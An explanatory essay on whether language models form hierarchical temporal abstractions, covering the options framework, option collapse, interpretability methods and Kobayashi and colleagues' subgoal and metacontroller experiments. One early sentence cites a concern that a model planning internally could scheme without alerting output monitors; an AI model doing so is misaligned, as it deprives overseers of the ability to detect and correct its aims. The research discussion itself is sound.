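# Do Language Models Develop Hierarchical Temporal Abstractions on Their Own?

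## What would count as a temporal hierarchy inside a language model

Temporal abstraction means choosing behaviour in units longer than a single elementary step. For example, a single decision to make tea guides several minutes of movement, without a separate decision for each muscle contraction. In a temporal hierarchy, longer choices like this govern shorter ones. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, have studied such hierarchies since the early 1990s and have often built them in by hand.

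Language models have no such part. Engineers train them to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training signal contains no goals, plans or paragraphs. Researchers don't yet know whether this training nevertheless produces internal states that change more slowly than the tokens, form early, persist for a while and direct what the model writes.

Researchers have different reasons for asking whether language models develop temporal hierarchies. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, raise a safety concern that a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting those who monitor its output. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, want to make reinforcement learning more efficient. When a reward comes only at the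 end of a long correct sequence, a model that explores by varying single tokens will rarely find that sequence. An agent with four possible moves and twenty steps to go faces about a trillion sequences. If it can instead choose among four reliable routines of five steps each, it faces 256.

### How the text comes out

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one element at a time, predicting each from those before it. Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

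In a transformer, the network design that most language models use, each token in the text has its own vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token itself and then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at that position. Both add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. The running sum at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. The usual reference for this description is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *The Residual Stream*, a chapter of an online book, stresses that components have no direct connections to one another, so one can affect another only through what it adds to the stream.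 After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

The idea of a temporal hierarchy fits language models slightly awkwardly, because a model builds a new residual stream for each token. A slowly changing state cannot stay in one place as a variable in a computer program does. At each position, either the layers recompute it or attention retrieves it from an earlier position. Saying that a model holds a goal for forty tokens therefore means that the same information is available, and has its effect, at forty successive positions.

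### Options

The standard vocabulary for extended actions comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning aims at the largest expected sum of rewards, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where a discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. No action in this scheme lasts longer than one step. Sutton and his co-authors looked for the smallest extension that would allow longer ones, and arrived at the option:

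$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the initiation set, the states in which the option may start; $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows while the option runs; and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option ends on reaching state $s$. Their everyday example is opening a door. The option can start only where there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it ends when the door is open. The agent uses a higher-level policy $\mu$ to choose an option, follows that option until it ends according to $\beta$, and then uses $\mu$ to choose again.

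An ordinary action is also an option, one that always ends after one step, so the framework has no sharp line between ordinary and abstract actions. Here, an abstract action is a single choice that fixes behaviour over many elementary steps, and a subgoal is the intermediate result it is meant to reach, such as the open door. Doing one option and then another is itself an option. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that a sequence of hundreds of elementary steps may shrink to a handful of decisions.

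When options last more than one step, an agent's next action depends on the option it is following as well as its current state, as Sutton and colleagues state formally. For example, two robots at the same spot in a corridor move differently if one is heading for the door and the other for its battery charger. A system predicting the agent's next action therefore does better if it can infer the option, which it can do only from the history. A language model predicting the next token of human writing is arguably always in this position.

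### Managers and workers

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, by Dayan and Hinton, described an earlier scheme modelled on a feudal estate. Managers set tasks for sub-managers, who set tasks for those below them, and only the lowest level acts directly on the world. A manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out an order, even if the order was a mistake (reward hiding). Each level sees only as much detail as its own choices need (information hiding). Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a 32-by-32 maze that they had repeatedly divided into quarters. The feudal learner started out slower than a standard one but became much faster, and a similar pattern followed when they moved the goal. They call the division into quarters "fairly arbitrary" and caution that they made little effort to tune the learning.

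*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a neural network with two modules. The Manager outputs a goal, which is the direction in which the agent's internal description of the game should shift over the next ten steps. The Worker chooses an action at every step and earns a bonus based on how closely the actual shift matches that direction.

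They deliberately kept the two learning signals separate. They could have trained the whole network with gradients from the Worker's actions, but they expected the Manager's goals to lose their meaning and become "just internal latent variables of the model". A language model is trained in much the way they avoided, with one loss whose gradients run through every layer. If they were right, a language model could contain slow states that strongly affect its output but do not correspond to any goal a person could name.

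### Why learned options tend to collapse

Hand-made hierarchies work when they suit the task. Getting a system to find its own has been much harder, and the best-known attempt shows why. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, let an agent learn the options' policies and termination conditions from the task's reward alone, with no subgoals supplied. Their rule for termination turns on a quantity called the advantage,

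$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,o)$ is the expected return from carrying on with option $o$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from choosing afresh. A negative advantage makes the option more likely to end there; a positive one makes it last. But suppose the higher-level policy always picks the best option. Then $V(s)$ is the value of the best option, the advantage is zero at most, and the rule can shorten options but never lengthen them.

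Bacon et al. report that options tend to get shorter over training. They say theory predicts this, since elementary actions are enough to solve any such task. Reward alone gives the agent no reason to commit to an option. To counter this in Atari games, they added a small constant, 0.01, to the advantage.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found in *When Waiting is not an Option* that, without a correction, the probability of termination quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted a single step. They then added a penalty $\eta$ for each switch, reasoning that deciding takes computation. An option that continues with probability $\kappa$ has an expected discounted length of $1/(1-\gamma\kappa)$, so the penalty per step is $\eta(1-\gamma\kappa)$, which shrinks as options get longer. In the maze-like game Amidar, the agent now held one option over long stretches and ended it at intersections,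 where a player would have to make a decision. With one version of the penalty set at 0.02, the score rose from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. However, under some other settings the agent scored lower than it did without a penalty, and under one it scored zero in Hero.

The opposite failure also occurs. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe options learned end to end as drifting towards one of two trivial solutions, either switching at every step or using a single option for the whole task. This doesn't always happen. In a small grid of four rooms, the option-critic's options tended to end near the doorways, and Bacon and his co-authors maintain that good results do not require an added incentive for longer options. Kobayashi and colleagues, however, say that such methods tend to fail in practice. Even successful discovery may not be worthwhile, since Klissarov and colleagues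 point out that finding the structure of a problem can take more data and computation than solving the problem directly. The extra work makes sense if the agent will reuse that structure.

Next-token training also gives two models the same loss if they assign the same probabilities, even if only one of them has anything like an option inside. So we can't easily argue from the objective that hierarchy must appear, and we have to examine the network's internals to find out whether it does.

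### Five tests

The table translates the options framework into things an experimenter can look for. These criteria are specific to this report and are not an established standard in reinforcement learning or interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks.

| Test | Counterpart in the options framework | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The state can be decoded | Which option is in force | No classifier can name the subgoal from the activations |
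| It causes behaviour | The option's policy $\pi$ | Overwriting the state leaves the output unchanged |
| It persists over many steps | $\beta$ stays low while the option runs | A different state at every token |
| It ends at a meaningful boundary | $\beta$ rises when the subgoal is reached | The state fades with no relation to what the text or agent has completed |
| It can be recombined in new orders | A higher-level policy $\mu$ over a shared stock of options | The state works only in sequences that occurred in training |

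The option-critic's two failures show why decoding and causation are not enough to establish a temporal hierarchy. When an agent switches options at every step, its current option may be easy to decode and does determine the next action, but it doesn't persist. The option does persist in an agent that uses the same one for everything, but that agent has no boundaries within the task and nothing to recombine.

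The five tests do not cover the initiation set. Most methods for discovering options, including that of Bacon and colleagues, assume that any option can start anywhere, and it would be odd to hold language models to a stricter rule. Persistence has no natural threshold, since a state that spans four words differs only in degree from one that spans a page, so it is more useful to report the span. The tests deliberately leave out usefulness, because a model might pass all five and be no better at long tasks as a result.

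### A predictable future is not a plan

The first test is not enough to establish planning. Being able to read a word from a model's activations, say, ten tokens before the model writes it does not show that the model has already picked that word. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher can predict many of its future tokens from its internal state, even though the model does no planning.

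Suppose a model generates each number by adding two to the last one. When it has just printed 6, its activations represent 6. A classifier trained on those activations to predict the number three places ahead will learn to map 6 to 12 and will always be right. But the classifier has learned that mapping itself, so the model need not have any state that represents 12, and nothing it computes now is aimed at reaching 12. If a researcher changes the internal 6 to an 8, the later number changes to 14, but only because each number in between has changed too.

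In ordinary text, a classifier can often predict what comes later from a model's activations even if the model hasn't planned it. For example, a recipe that has reached the oven will probably mention a temperature soon, so a classifier can predict the temperature from activations that register "recipe, near the oven". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that claims of planning need causal evidence, and their definition also requires that the planned word influence the words leading up to it.

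### What the instruments can establish

Nearly all the evidence comes from four techniques. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Kobayashi and colleagues, for example, train a linear classifier to identify an agent's destination from the residual stream at a single time step. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which probes decoded information that the model did not use. Restricting the probe to a linear function limits how much it can compute by itself, but as the number example shows, a simple rule is sometimes enough.

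Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on a particular activation. The researcher runs a model on "The capital of Italy is" and saves the residual stream vector at the country's name. Then they run it on "The capital of France is", replace the vector at the same place with the saved one, and let the run finish. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, it depends on something in the patched vector. The vector holds many things at once, so it is less clear which of them matters. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

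An effect that appears fifty tokens after a patch is weak evidence that the patched state lasted fifty tokens. Once the patched run outputs a different word, the model reads that word as input, and the word alone can cause all the later differences, even if the patched state vanished immediately. To test whether the state lasted, the experimenter has to check the activations along the way or hold the intervening text fixed.

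In steering, researchers change a model's activations during generation to push its output in a chosen direction, often by adding a fixed vector. Kobayashi and colleagues instead use a learned matrix $U$ and replace each residual-stream vector $e$ with $e + Ue$. If one such change makes a model carry out a long, coherent course of action, the network must already contain machinery that can turn a single internal setting into many coordinated steps. This shows what the model can do under outside control, but not whether it ever selects that setting on its own. A strong enough change may also drive the model into states it would never otherwise reach. To find the right change, researchers have usually needed labelled examples of the behaviour.

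Sparse features address the problem that a whole vector holds many things at once. Researchers train an auxiliary network to re-express activations as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input, in the hope that each non-zero entry stands for one recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use take the input $h$ of one of the model's MLPs and predict its output:

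$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

where $f$ is an activation function, the entries of $z$ are the features, and $\tilde{h}'$ is the predicted output. People then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. The labels are interpretations, and the auxiliary network is an approximation of the model. Interventions are the check on both. Hanna and Ameisen set a feature to zero to see whether the behaviour suffers, or multiply it by five to see whether a missing behaviour appears, and repeat the exercise on randomly chosen features for comparison. Their method for tracing how features affect one another holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so it does not explain why attention fetched a given piece of information.

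### Three ways of not designing it in

Saying that a hierarchy emerged "on its own" can mean that it wasn't built into the architecture. A standard transformer applies the same layers at every position and has no module that runs at a slower timescale. The feudal network of Vezhnevets and colleagues has such a module, and the option-critic has separate outputs for each option's policy and termination, so finding two levels in these systems would not be a discovery.

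"On their own" can also mean that the training objective does not explicitly reward a hierarchy. Next-token loss scores one step at a time, whereas the Worker's bonus for following the Manager, or a penalty for switching options, directly encourages hierarchical behaviour. Or it can mean that the data have no labels marking where one subgoal ends and the next begins. Using labels to train a probe afterwards does not count against the claim, since the model's weights stay the same. Components added after training are harder to classify. The metacontroller of Kobayashi and colleagues, a second network that learns when to switch the modifications it makes to a frozen model, is itself partly hierarchical by design.

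Before that addition, their models are free of design in all three senses. They learned to predict the actions and observations of expert agents from records without rewards, goals or task descriptions. But those agents were walking to coloured locations in a prescribed order, on tasks that the researchers had built out of subgoals, so the data already contained the hierarchy that the models had to recover. Human writing is similar, if messier, since people write in sentences, paragraphs and proofs, mostly with some aim in mind. This makes the fifth test important, because a model that had only memorised whole routes would reproduce the training sequences but fail when the same subgoals appeared in a new order.

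## Subgoals in models trained to predict an agent's next action

The most direct test of whether prediction alone can produce subgoals used simulated agents rather than language. Kobayashi and colleagues at Google trained small networks to predict the agents' movements. The researchers had chosen the agents' subgoals themselves, so they could compare what a network had learned with the correct subgoals. Nobody has a similar record of the subgoals in human writing, where even the author might struggle to say what each word was for.

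### Two small worlds

The simpler world is a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight cells of different colours. An agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and has to step on certain colours in a set order. The episode ends if the agent steps on a wrong colour or takes more than 100 steps. A program places the colours, walls and agent at random for every episode. This allows more than $10^{19}$ layouts, so a network cannot do well by memorising routes.

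The other world uses the ant, a standard four-legged body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The ant also visits colours in order, on a 4-by-4 board with four colours and one wall. It sets the torque at eight joints at each time step, for up to 500 steps, and has no single action for "move left". It fails if it walks into the wall or if its torso gets too low or too high. Reaching a colour takes a long run of small joint movements, so the gap between a subgoal and an elementary action is much wider than in the grid.

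To get recordings of competent behaviour, the researchers calculated shortest paths for the grid and had agents follow them. For the ant, they trained an agent by reinforcement learning, giving it an arrow for every cell that pointed along the shortest path and extra reward for moving that way. The trained agent completed about 80% of the training tasks. The recordings contain what the agent observed and what it did, with no labels for the task or its subgoals. Each observation includes the position of every colour, but not which colour comes next.

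A network with parameters $\theta$ then learns to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \left[ -\ln p_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) - \lambda \ln p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}) \right]$$

over all the recordings. Here $o_{1:t}$ is everything the agent has observed up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it took, and $o_{t+1}$ is what it observed next. The first term penalises the network for giving the actual action a low probability, just as a language model's loss does with the actual next token. The second does the same for the next observation, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts.

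For the grid, Kobayashi and colleagues used a six-layer transformer with a residual stream of 256 numbers. By a rough count, its layers have about three million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. For the ant, they used an eight-layer state-space model, a type of recurrent network that carries a fixed-size summary of the past from each step to the next instead of looking back with attention as a transformer does. They trained ten copies of each model from different random starting points. Neither model was trained on language, and the state-space model also differs from a transformer in having a recurrent state, which could hold slowly changing information.

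### Reading the subgoal

In the grid, a subgoal is a pair of numbered colours that an agent always visits in order: 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 or 6-7. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the trained transformer and fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict the current subgoal. The probe was right about 30% of the time in the early layers, and its accuracy jumped to about 50% roughly halfway through the network.

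The network beats the 25% expected from guessing among four subgoals, so it has clearly picked up something, but 25% is a low baseline. Each colour belongs to only one pair, so once an agent has stepped on colour 0, anyone who knows the training tasks can be certain that it is pursuing 0-1. After it completes a pair, the training tasks leave only two candidates for the next one. All four are possible only at the start of an episode. If the tasks were equally common and each walk between colours took equally long, an observer could identify the subgoal about 71% of the time from the last coloured cell alone, without using the agent's direction.

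Some errors are unavoidable. As Kobayashi and colleagues point out, an agent heading to red may take the same first steps as one heading to green, and a network given only the past can't distinguish them until their paths diverge. That explains errors on the way to the first colour of a pair, but not the second. Either the transformer doesn't keep track of everything the history reveals, or it stores some of that information in a form that a linear probe can't read. The probe results therefore pass the first of the five tests, but not impressively.

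Accuracy in the last layer also fell once the transformer had trained for more than about 100,000 steps, plausibly because that layer only has to produce the next move. Two agents with different subgoals may both need to step left, and the last layer can produce that move without distinguishing between their subgoals.

### Setting the subgoal

The researchers next tested whether changing the network's internal activations could make it pursue a subgoal they chose. They again kept the network frozen and gave each subgoal $g$ its own matrix $U_g$. While $g$ was the current subgoal, they added $U_g e$ to every residual-stream vector $e$ at one chosen layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. They fitted the matrices, which they call controllers, to make the expert's recorded actions more probable. This step did use the true subgoal labels, to select which matrix to apply at each moment.

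These matrices have little capacity to plan a route themselves. In the grid experiment, the researchers limited each one to rank 16, so it can respond to only 16 directions in a 256-dimensional space and write to only 16, which takes 8,192 numbers instead of 65,536. They also trained the matrices for just 200 steps, compared with 256,000 for the transformer. A linear map that small can't compute a path around walls on a board that wasn't in its training data. It can specify a destination for the later layers, but those layers must already be able to produce the moves that reach it.

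Kobayashi and colleagues found that controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though the subgoal remained easy to decode in later layers. The network may have already settled the next move by the late layers, so that changing the subgoal there has little effect, whereas a change in the middle leaves several layers to turn the new subgoal into a move. Whether a subgoal can be decoded from a layer and whether it affects behaviour from there therefore need separate tests.

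### Orders that never occurred in training

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested the controllers on subgoals in an unfamiliar order. They published their task lists, so we can check how unfamiliar it was. Each subgoal is a pair of colours. The grid has 16 training tasks of three subgoals each, while the test task has six subgoals, with the colour sequence 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3. If we label the pairs 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7 as A, B, C and D, the test is A-B-C-D-A-B. The lists compare as follows.

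| Subgoal just completed | What comes next in training | What comes next in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A (colours 0-1) | C or D | B |
| B (colours 2-3) | A or D | C |
| C (colours 4-5) | A or B | D |
| D (colours 6-7) | B or C | A |

None of the five transitions in the test occurs in training. There are twelve ways to follow one subgoal with a different one. The training tasks use eight of them, in every possible three-subgoal combination, and the test uses the other four, one of them twice. The ant's tasks follow the same pattern, with single colours as subgoals. The ant trains on sequences of three colours, and its test, 0-1-2-3, contains only transitions that are absent from training.

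When the pretrained network generated actions freely in these tests, it completed the required sequence roughly once in a million attempts, because it kept reproducing the sequences it had learned. The same frozen network could carry out the longer, unfamiliar sequences when researchers switched on the labelled controllers in the right order. Its ability to walk to colour 2 therefore didn't depend on having just come from colour 5 or 7, even though the agent in training had always come from one of them unless colour 2 was its first target.

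This is good evidence on the fifth test, recombination, and on the second, causing behaviour. It is much weaker evidence on persistence and endings. The experimenters applied the matrix at every step, so the network did not have to maintain the subgoal itself. The labels also determined when to switch matrices. The metacontroller addresses the problem of finding the subgoals and switching points without labels.

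### What helped and what hurt

Kobayashi and colleagues also varied how they trained the grid transformer, and measured how well it had learned the subgoals by the controllers' success on unfamiliar sequences. Longer training generally helped, whether the transformer had four, six or eight layers. Weight decay also helped, though too much of it made the results worse. It repeatedly shrinks a network's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions.

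Training the models to predict the next observation as well as the next action also helped. When observation prediction had very little weight in the loss, some of the transformers failed to learn usable subgoals. The researchers suspect this is specific to their grid. It is still a reason for care in applying the result elsewhere, since a small change in the loss sometimes kept the same architecture from learning usable subgoals.

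To see whether the experts had to be flawless, the researchers replaced some of their moves with random ones, excluding moves that would have ended the episode. The subgoals survived this well, which matters for any comparison with human writing, since writing is full of detours. But random moves are a milder disruption than a writer changing their mind halfway through a paragraph, because an agent that makes a few random moves on its way to red is still going to red.

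### What the model added to its data

These results may not count as emergence, because the researchers built the subgoals into the agent whose actions the network predicts. A network can better predict the output of a two-level system if it infers the hidden upper level.

The number of subgoals, their content, and the network's commitment to them all came from the data. The recorded experts stick with a subgoal until they reach it, so a network that imitates them learns from the start that subgoals persist over many steps. Prediction avoids the option-critic's collapse into single-step options because the experts have already solved the problem.

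The network seems to store subgoals separately from the contexts in which they occurred. The training data didn't require this, since a network with separate machinery for "go to 2 after 5" and "go to 2 after 7" could have predicted the recordings equally well. But such a network would contain nothing for an experimenter to switch on after colour 1, a transition that never occurs in training, so the success on the missing transitions counts against this possibility.

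When the researchers trained the transformer for longer but kept the procedure for fitting the controllers the same, the controllers generalised better. That improvement must come from something the transformer learned, so the results can't be due only to fitting the matrices with the correct labels.

There is no sign, though, that the network learned a higher-level policy for choosing subgoals. In the training tasks, each subgoal has two possible successors, which appear equally often in the task list. If the tasks were equally common, an agent's past would not reveal which successor came next, and a predictor could do no better than give both equal probability until the agent's movements showed where it was going. The researchers' task list determined each next subgoal, so the network had no reason to learn to choose it well. In the terms of the options framework, the network learned several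 policies $\pi$ that respond to an instruction, and the labels served as the higher-level policy $\mu$ that gives the instructions.

How far this applies to language probably depends on whether human writing has a similar structure. The grid has four subgoals, all possible on every board, and each appears in thousands of recordings with its steps arranged differently. Some routines in text, such as closing a letter or checking a sum, may recur in the same way. But many of a writer's aims occur once, in one context, and training would do far less to make a network separate those from their context.

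### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks

Some game-playing networks also represent what they will do several moves later, although their training was not built from a list of subgoals. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. The remaining network is a transformer that takes in a position and picks a move in a single pass, with one residual stream for each of the 64 squares. Its developers had trained it by supervised learning on games in which an earlier model used tree search, a method that explores possible continuations before choosing a move. The training targets therefore already reflected looking ahead, so a version of the same objection applies. The network may have learned to look ahead because it was imitating a system that did.

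Jenner and colleagues picked 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. One square at a time, they replaced the network's activations with those from a slightly altered position. Patching the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, typically cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 in the tenth layer, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the squares with no known role cut the log odds by an average of 0.55. A simple probe also predicted the player's second move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Because the puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, the results show that the network can look ahead but don't establish how often it does.

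Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play, though this varied a lot with the position. A plan inside the network does not always determine the move it chooses. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the look-ahead analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether the mechanism had failed or something else had overridden it. According to its subtitle, the cause was learned priors, meaning the network's general habits about which moves are good.

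Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps, without expert recordings to imitate or a built-in model of the rules. Linear probes on the network's internal state could predict, for each square, which way the agent would later push a box from it. To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered its internal state to favour the long one. Altering the last layer made the network push the box along the long route and solve the level 81% of the time, compared with 4% for random changes of similar size.

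*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports long plans in a similar network, predicting box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But when the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually found and followed a better one. It seems to keep revising its plan, unlike an option that runs until it reaches its subgoal.

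Even a fifty-move plan in the Sokoban network consists of elementary moves, each stored at the square where it will happen. No single setting stands for "get this box to that target", so the plan is not an abstract action. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the plan to particular components of the network and found the nearest thing to separate timescales. Some components hold moves due within about ten steps, and others hold moves further off. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term components store the second move until the first box has passed, and then the short-term ones take over. Erasing the stored contents of the path components at each step cut the share of levels solved by about 58%, compared with about 11% when the other components were erased. The network therefore depends on memory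 that outlasts a single move, and it learned to use that memory from reward. These experiments did not test whether next-step prediction would have taught it the same thing.

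## Finding the subgoals without labels and reinforcing them

Kobayashi and colleagues next dropped the subgoal labels. They added a second network, the metacontroller, that must learn from unlabelled recordings which controller to apply and when to change it. They then used reinforcement learning to choose among the settings it had found, keeping the base model frozen throughout.

### How the metacontroller works

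The metacontroller acts at the middle layer of the base model. At each time step, it reads the residual-stream vector $e_t$ and produces a matrix $U_t$. The base model then continues with $e_t + U_t e_t$ in place of $e_t$. The labelled controllers had the same form.

During training, a recurrent network runs over the whole recording and condenses it into 32 numbers. An encoder takes this summary, the current vector and a memory of earlier steps, and outputs the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$ of a Gaussian distribution. The program draws a proposed code $\tilde{z}_t$, a list of eight numbers, from that distribution. The summary covers later steps because an agent's first few steps often don't show which colour it is heading for.

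A switching unit then outputs a gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the proposal gets through:

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde{z}_t + (1-\beta_t) z_{t-1}$$

At $\beta_t = 0$ the old code stays unchanged, at $\beta_t = 1$ the proposal replaces it completely, and values in between blend the two. To hold a code for a long stretch, the gate has to stay very close to zero, because even a constant value of 0.02 would leave less than half of the original code after forty steps.

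Finally, a decoder turns the code $z_t$ into the matrix $U_t$. The same code always gives the same matrix, so holding a code for forty steps applies the same rule to forty successive vectors. In this version of an option, the code specifies which option is active, and the gate serves as its termination condition.

Unlike the encoder, the switching unit uses only present and past information. The researchers wanted it to work during reinforcement learning, when future steps aren't available, and they assumed that the residual stream would make it clear when a subgoal was over. That assumption is safe in these two worlds, where the observation shows the agent standing on the colour it was heading for, but less safe for prose, where a reader often notices that an argument has finished only when the next one begins. To get around this, the researchers suggest giving the switching unit access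 to future steps during training, then training another unit to copy its decisions without that access.

### What the loss rewards

The metacontroller learns by minimising

$$L(\phi) = \sum_t \left[ -\ln p_{\theta,\phi}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) \right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for its own parameters and $\theta$ for those of the frozen base model. The first term is small when the controlled model gives the expert's actual move a high probability. On its own it would invite a kind of cheating. The encoder has seen the whole recording, so it could put the next move into the code at every step, and the model would predict perfectly without anything resembling a subgoal.

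The second term prevents this by limiting how much information the codes can carry. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and here it works out as

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \left( \mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2 \right)$$

over the eight numbers in the code. If the encoder outputs the standard Gaussian whatever happens in the recording, the cost is zero and the code carries no information. If it wants one of the eight numbers to be reliably near 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, that number alone costs about 2.3. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much such costs count against better prediction.

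This loss has no term that counts switches, but holding a code adds little to it. While the gate is near zero, the proposal has no influence on the code, so the encoder can output the standard Gaussian and add nothing to the loss. When the gate opens, the proposal has to carry information about what comes next, which adds to the loss. An accurate description of the recording with few informative switches therefore has a lower loss than one with many.

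The standard Gaussian also doesn't depend on earlier subgoals, so neither does the penalty on a proposal. Kobayashi and colleagues chose it partly to encourage codes that can follow one another in any order. This becomes important later because the base model had learned that only certain subgoals follow one another, while sampling codes from the Gaussian ignores those patterns by design.

After training, the gate behaved almost like an on-off switch. In the plotted recordings, three from each world, $\beta_t$ stays near 0 for long stretches and jumps close to 1 when the expert moves to its next subgoal. The researchers call the match "essentially perfect", although they show it with examples and don't give an error rate. The result is more impressive for the ant, because its observations and joint torques are continuous and nothing in its movements is labelled as a new stage.

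They also stress that they got sparse switching without a switching penalty, which Harb and colleagues had needed to stop options from collapsing to single steps. The loss contains no explicit penalty of this kind, but its KL term probably has some of the same effect, for the reason just given, and so pushes the metacontroller towards long actions.

### Frozen and co-trained base models

The metacontroller is built to hold a code over time, and its training loss favors doing so. It might therefore divide any recording of goal-directed behavior into long segments, whatever the base model had learned. The neat segmentation would then reflect the metacontroller's design and training, and would be only weak evidence about what a model learns from next-step prediction.

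The researchers' main evidence against this is a comparison in which they kept the metacontroller and its loss the same but let the base model's parameters change during training. They trained both versions with many values of $\alpha$ and plotted the distortion and rate for each. The distortion is the loss on predicting actions, and the rate is the KL divergence, or roughly how much information the codes carry. A curve through these points shows how much prediction improves as the codes are allowed to carry more information.

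With the frozen base model, the curve has a gap at a certain rate, where slightly more information sharply improves prediction. The metacontrollers on the better-predicting side of the gap are the ones whose switches line up with the subgoals.

Some made-up numbers show why the gap matters. Suppose a metacontroller could settle on any of three solutions:

| Solution | Rate | Distortion | Total loss |
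|---|---|---|---|
| One switch at the start | 3 | 10 | $10 + 3\alpha$ |
| A switch at each subgoal | 4 | 6 | $6 + 4\alpha$ |
| Many switches | 12 | 5 | $5 + 12\alpha$ |

The middle solution has the lowest loss for every $\alpha$ between 1/8 and 4, so training would find the subgoals across a 32-fold range, and $\alpha$ would not need precise tuning. In the real experiment, the gap similarly means that subgoal-aligned switching is the best solution over a wide range of $\alpha$.

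When the base model could change too, this structure disappeared. For most values of $\alpha$, the gate opened once at the beginning and never again, so a single option covered the whole task. Vezhnevets and colleagues had described this as one of two trivial solutions.

A rough count of bits suggests why. Each world has 16 training tasks, so a code that names the whole task needs about four bits, while three separate codes that each name one of four subgoals need about six. If the base model can still learn, it can learn to turn the shorter code into the full route. A frozen model can't, so the metacontroller has to work with whatever settings the model already responds to, and these apparently correspond to individual subgoals.

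This is the best reason to think that the structure lies in the pretrained model. Both versions used the same gate and loss, so those alone can't produce the segmentation.

The ant-world comparison isolates the effect of freezing much better than the grid comparison does. In the grid, the co-trained base model started from random parameters, and its loss had no term for predicting the next observation. Some of the earlier transformers had failed to learn usable subgoals when that term had too little weight, so the co-trained model may have been at a disadvantage from the start. In the ant world, the co-trained model started from the pretrained parameters, so it began with the same internal structure as the frozen one, but it still ended up with a single switch. This result also shows that the structure is fragile, since further training on a slightly different objective was enough to remove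 it or make it irrelevant.

The curves also rest on less data than most of the paper's results. Each pretrained model has its own curve, and averaging them would blur the gap, so the researchers picked one base model at random and trained ten metacontrollers on it for each value of $\alpha$. They decided by hand which switching patterns matched the subgoals. In the grid, they also sampled the gate differently because this gave a cleaner curve. These choices don't mean the gap isn't real, but we don't know how large it is in the other nine models, or whether a second person would have labelled the patterns the same way.

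### Reinforcement learning on the codes

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether the codes were useful for learning something new on the unfamiliar sequences from the earlier controller experiment, which had six subgoals in the grid and four in the ant world. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it completes the whole sequence and nothing otherwise. It can't observe what the sequence is, so it has to find out by trial and error.

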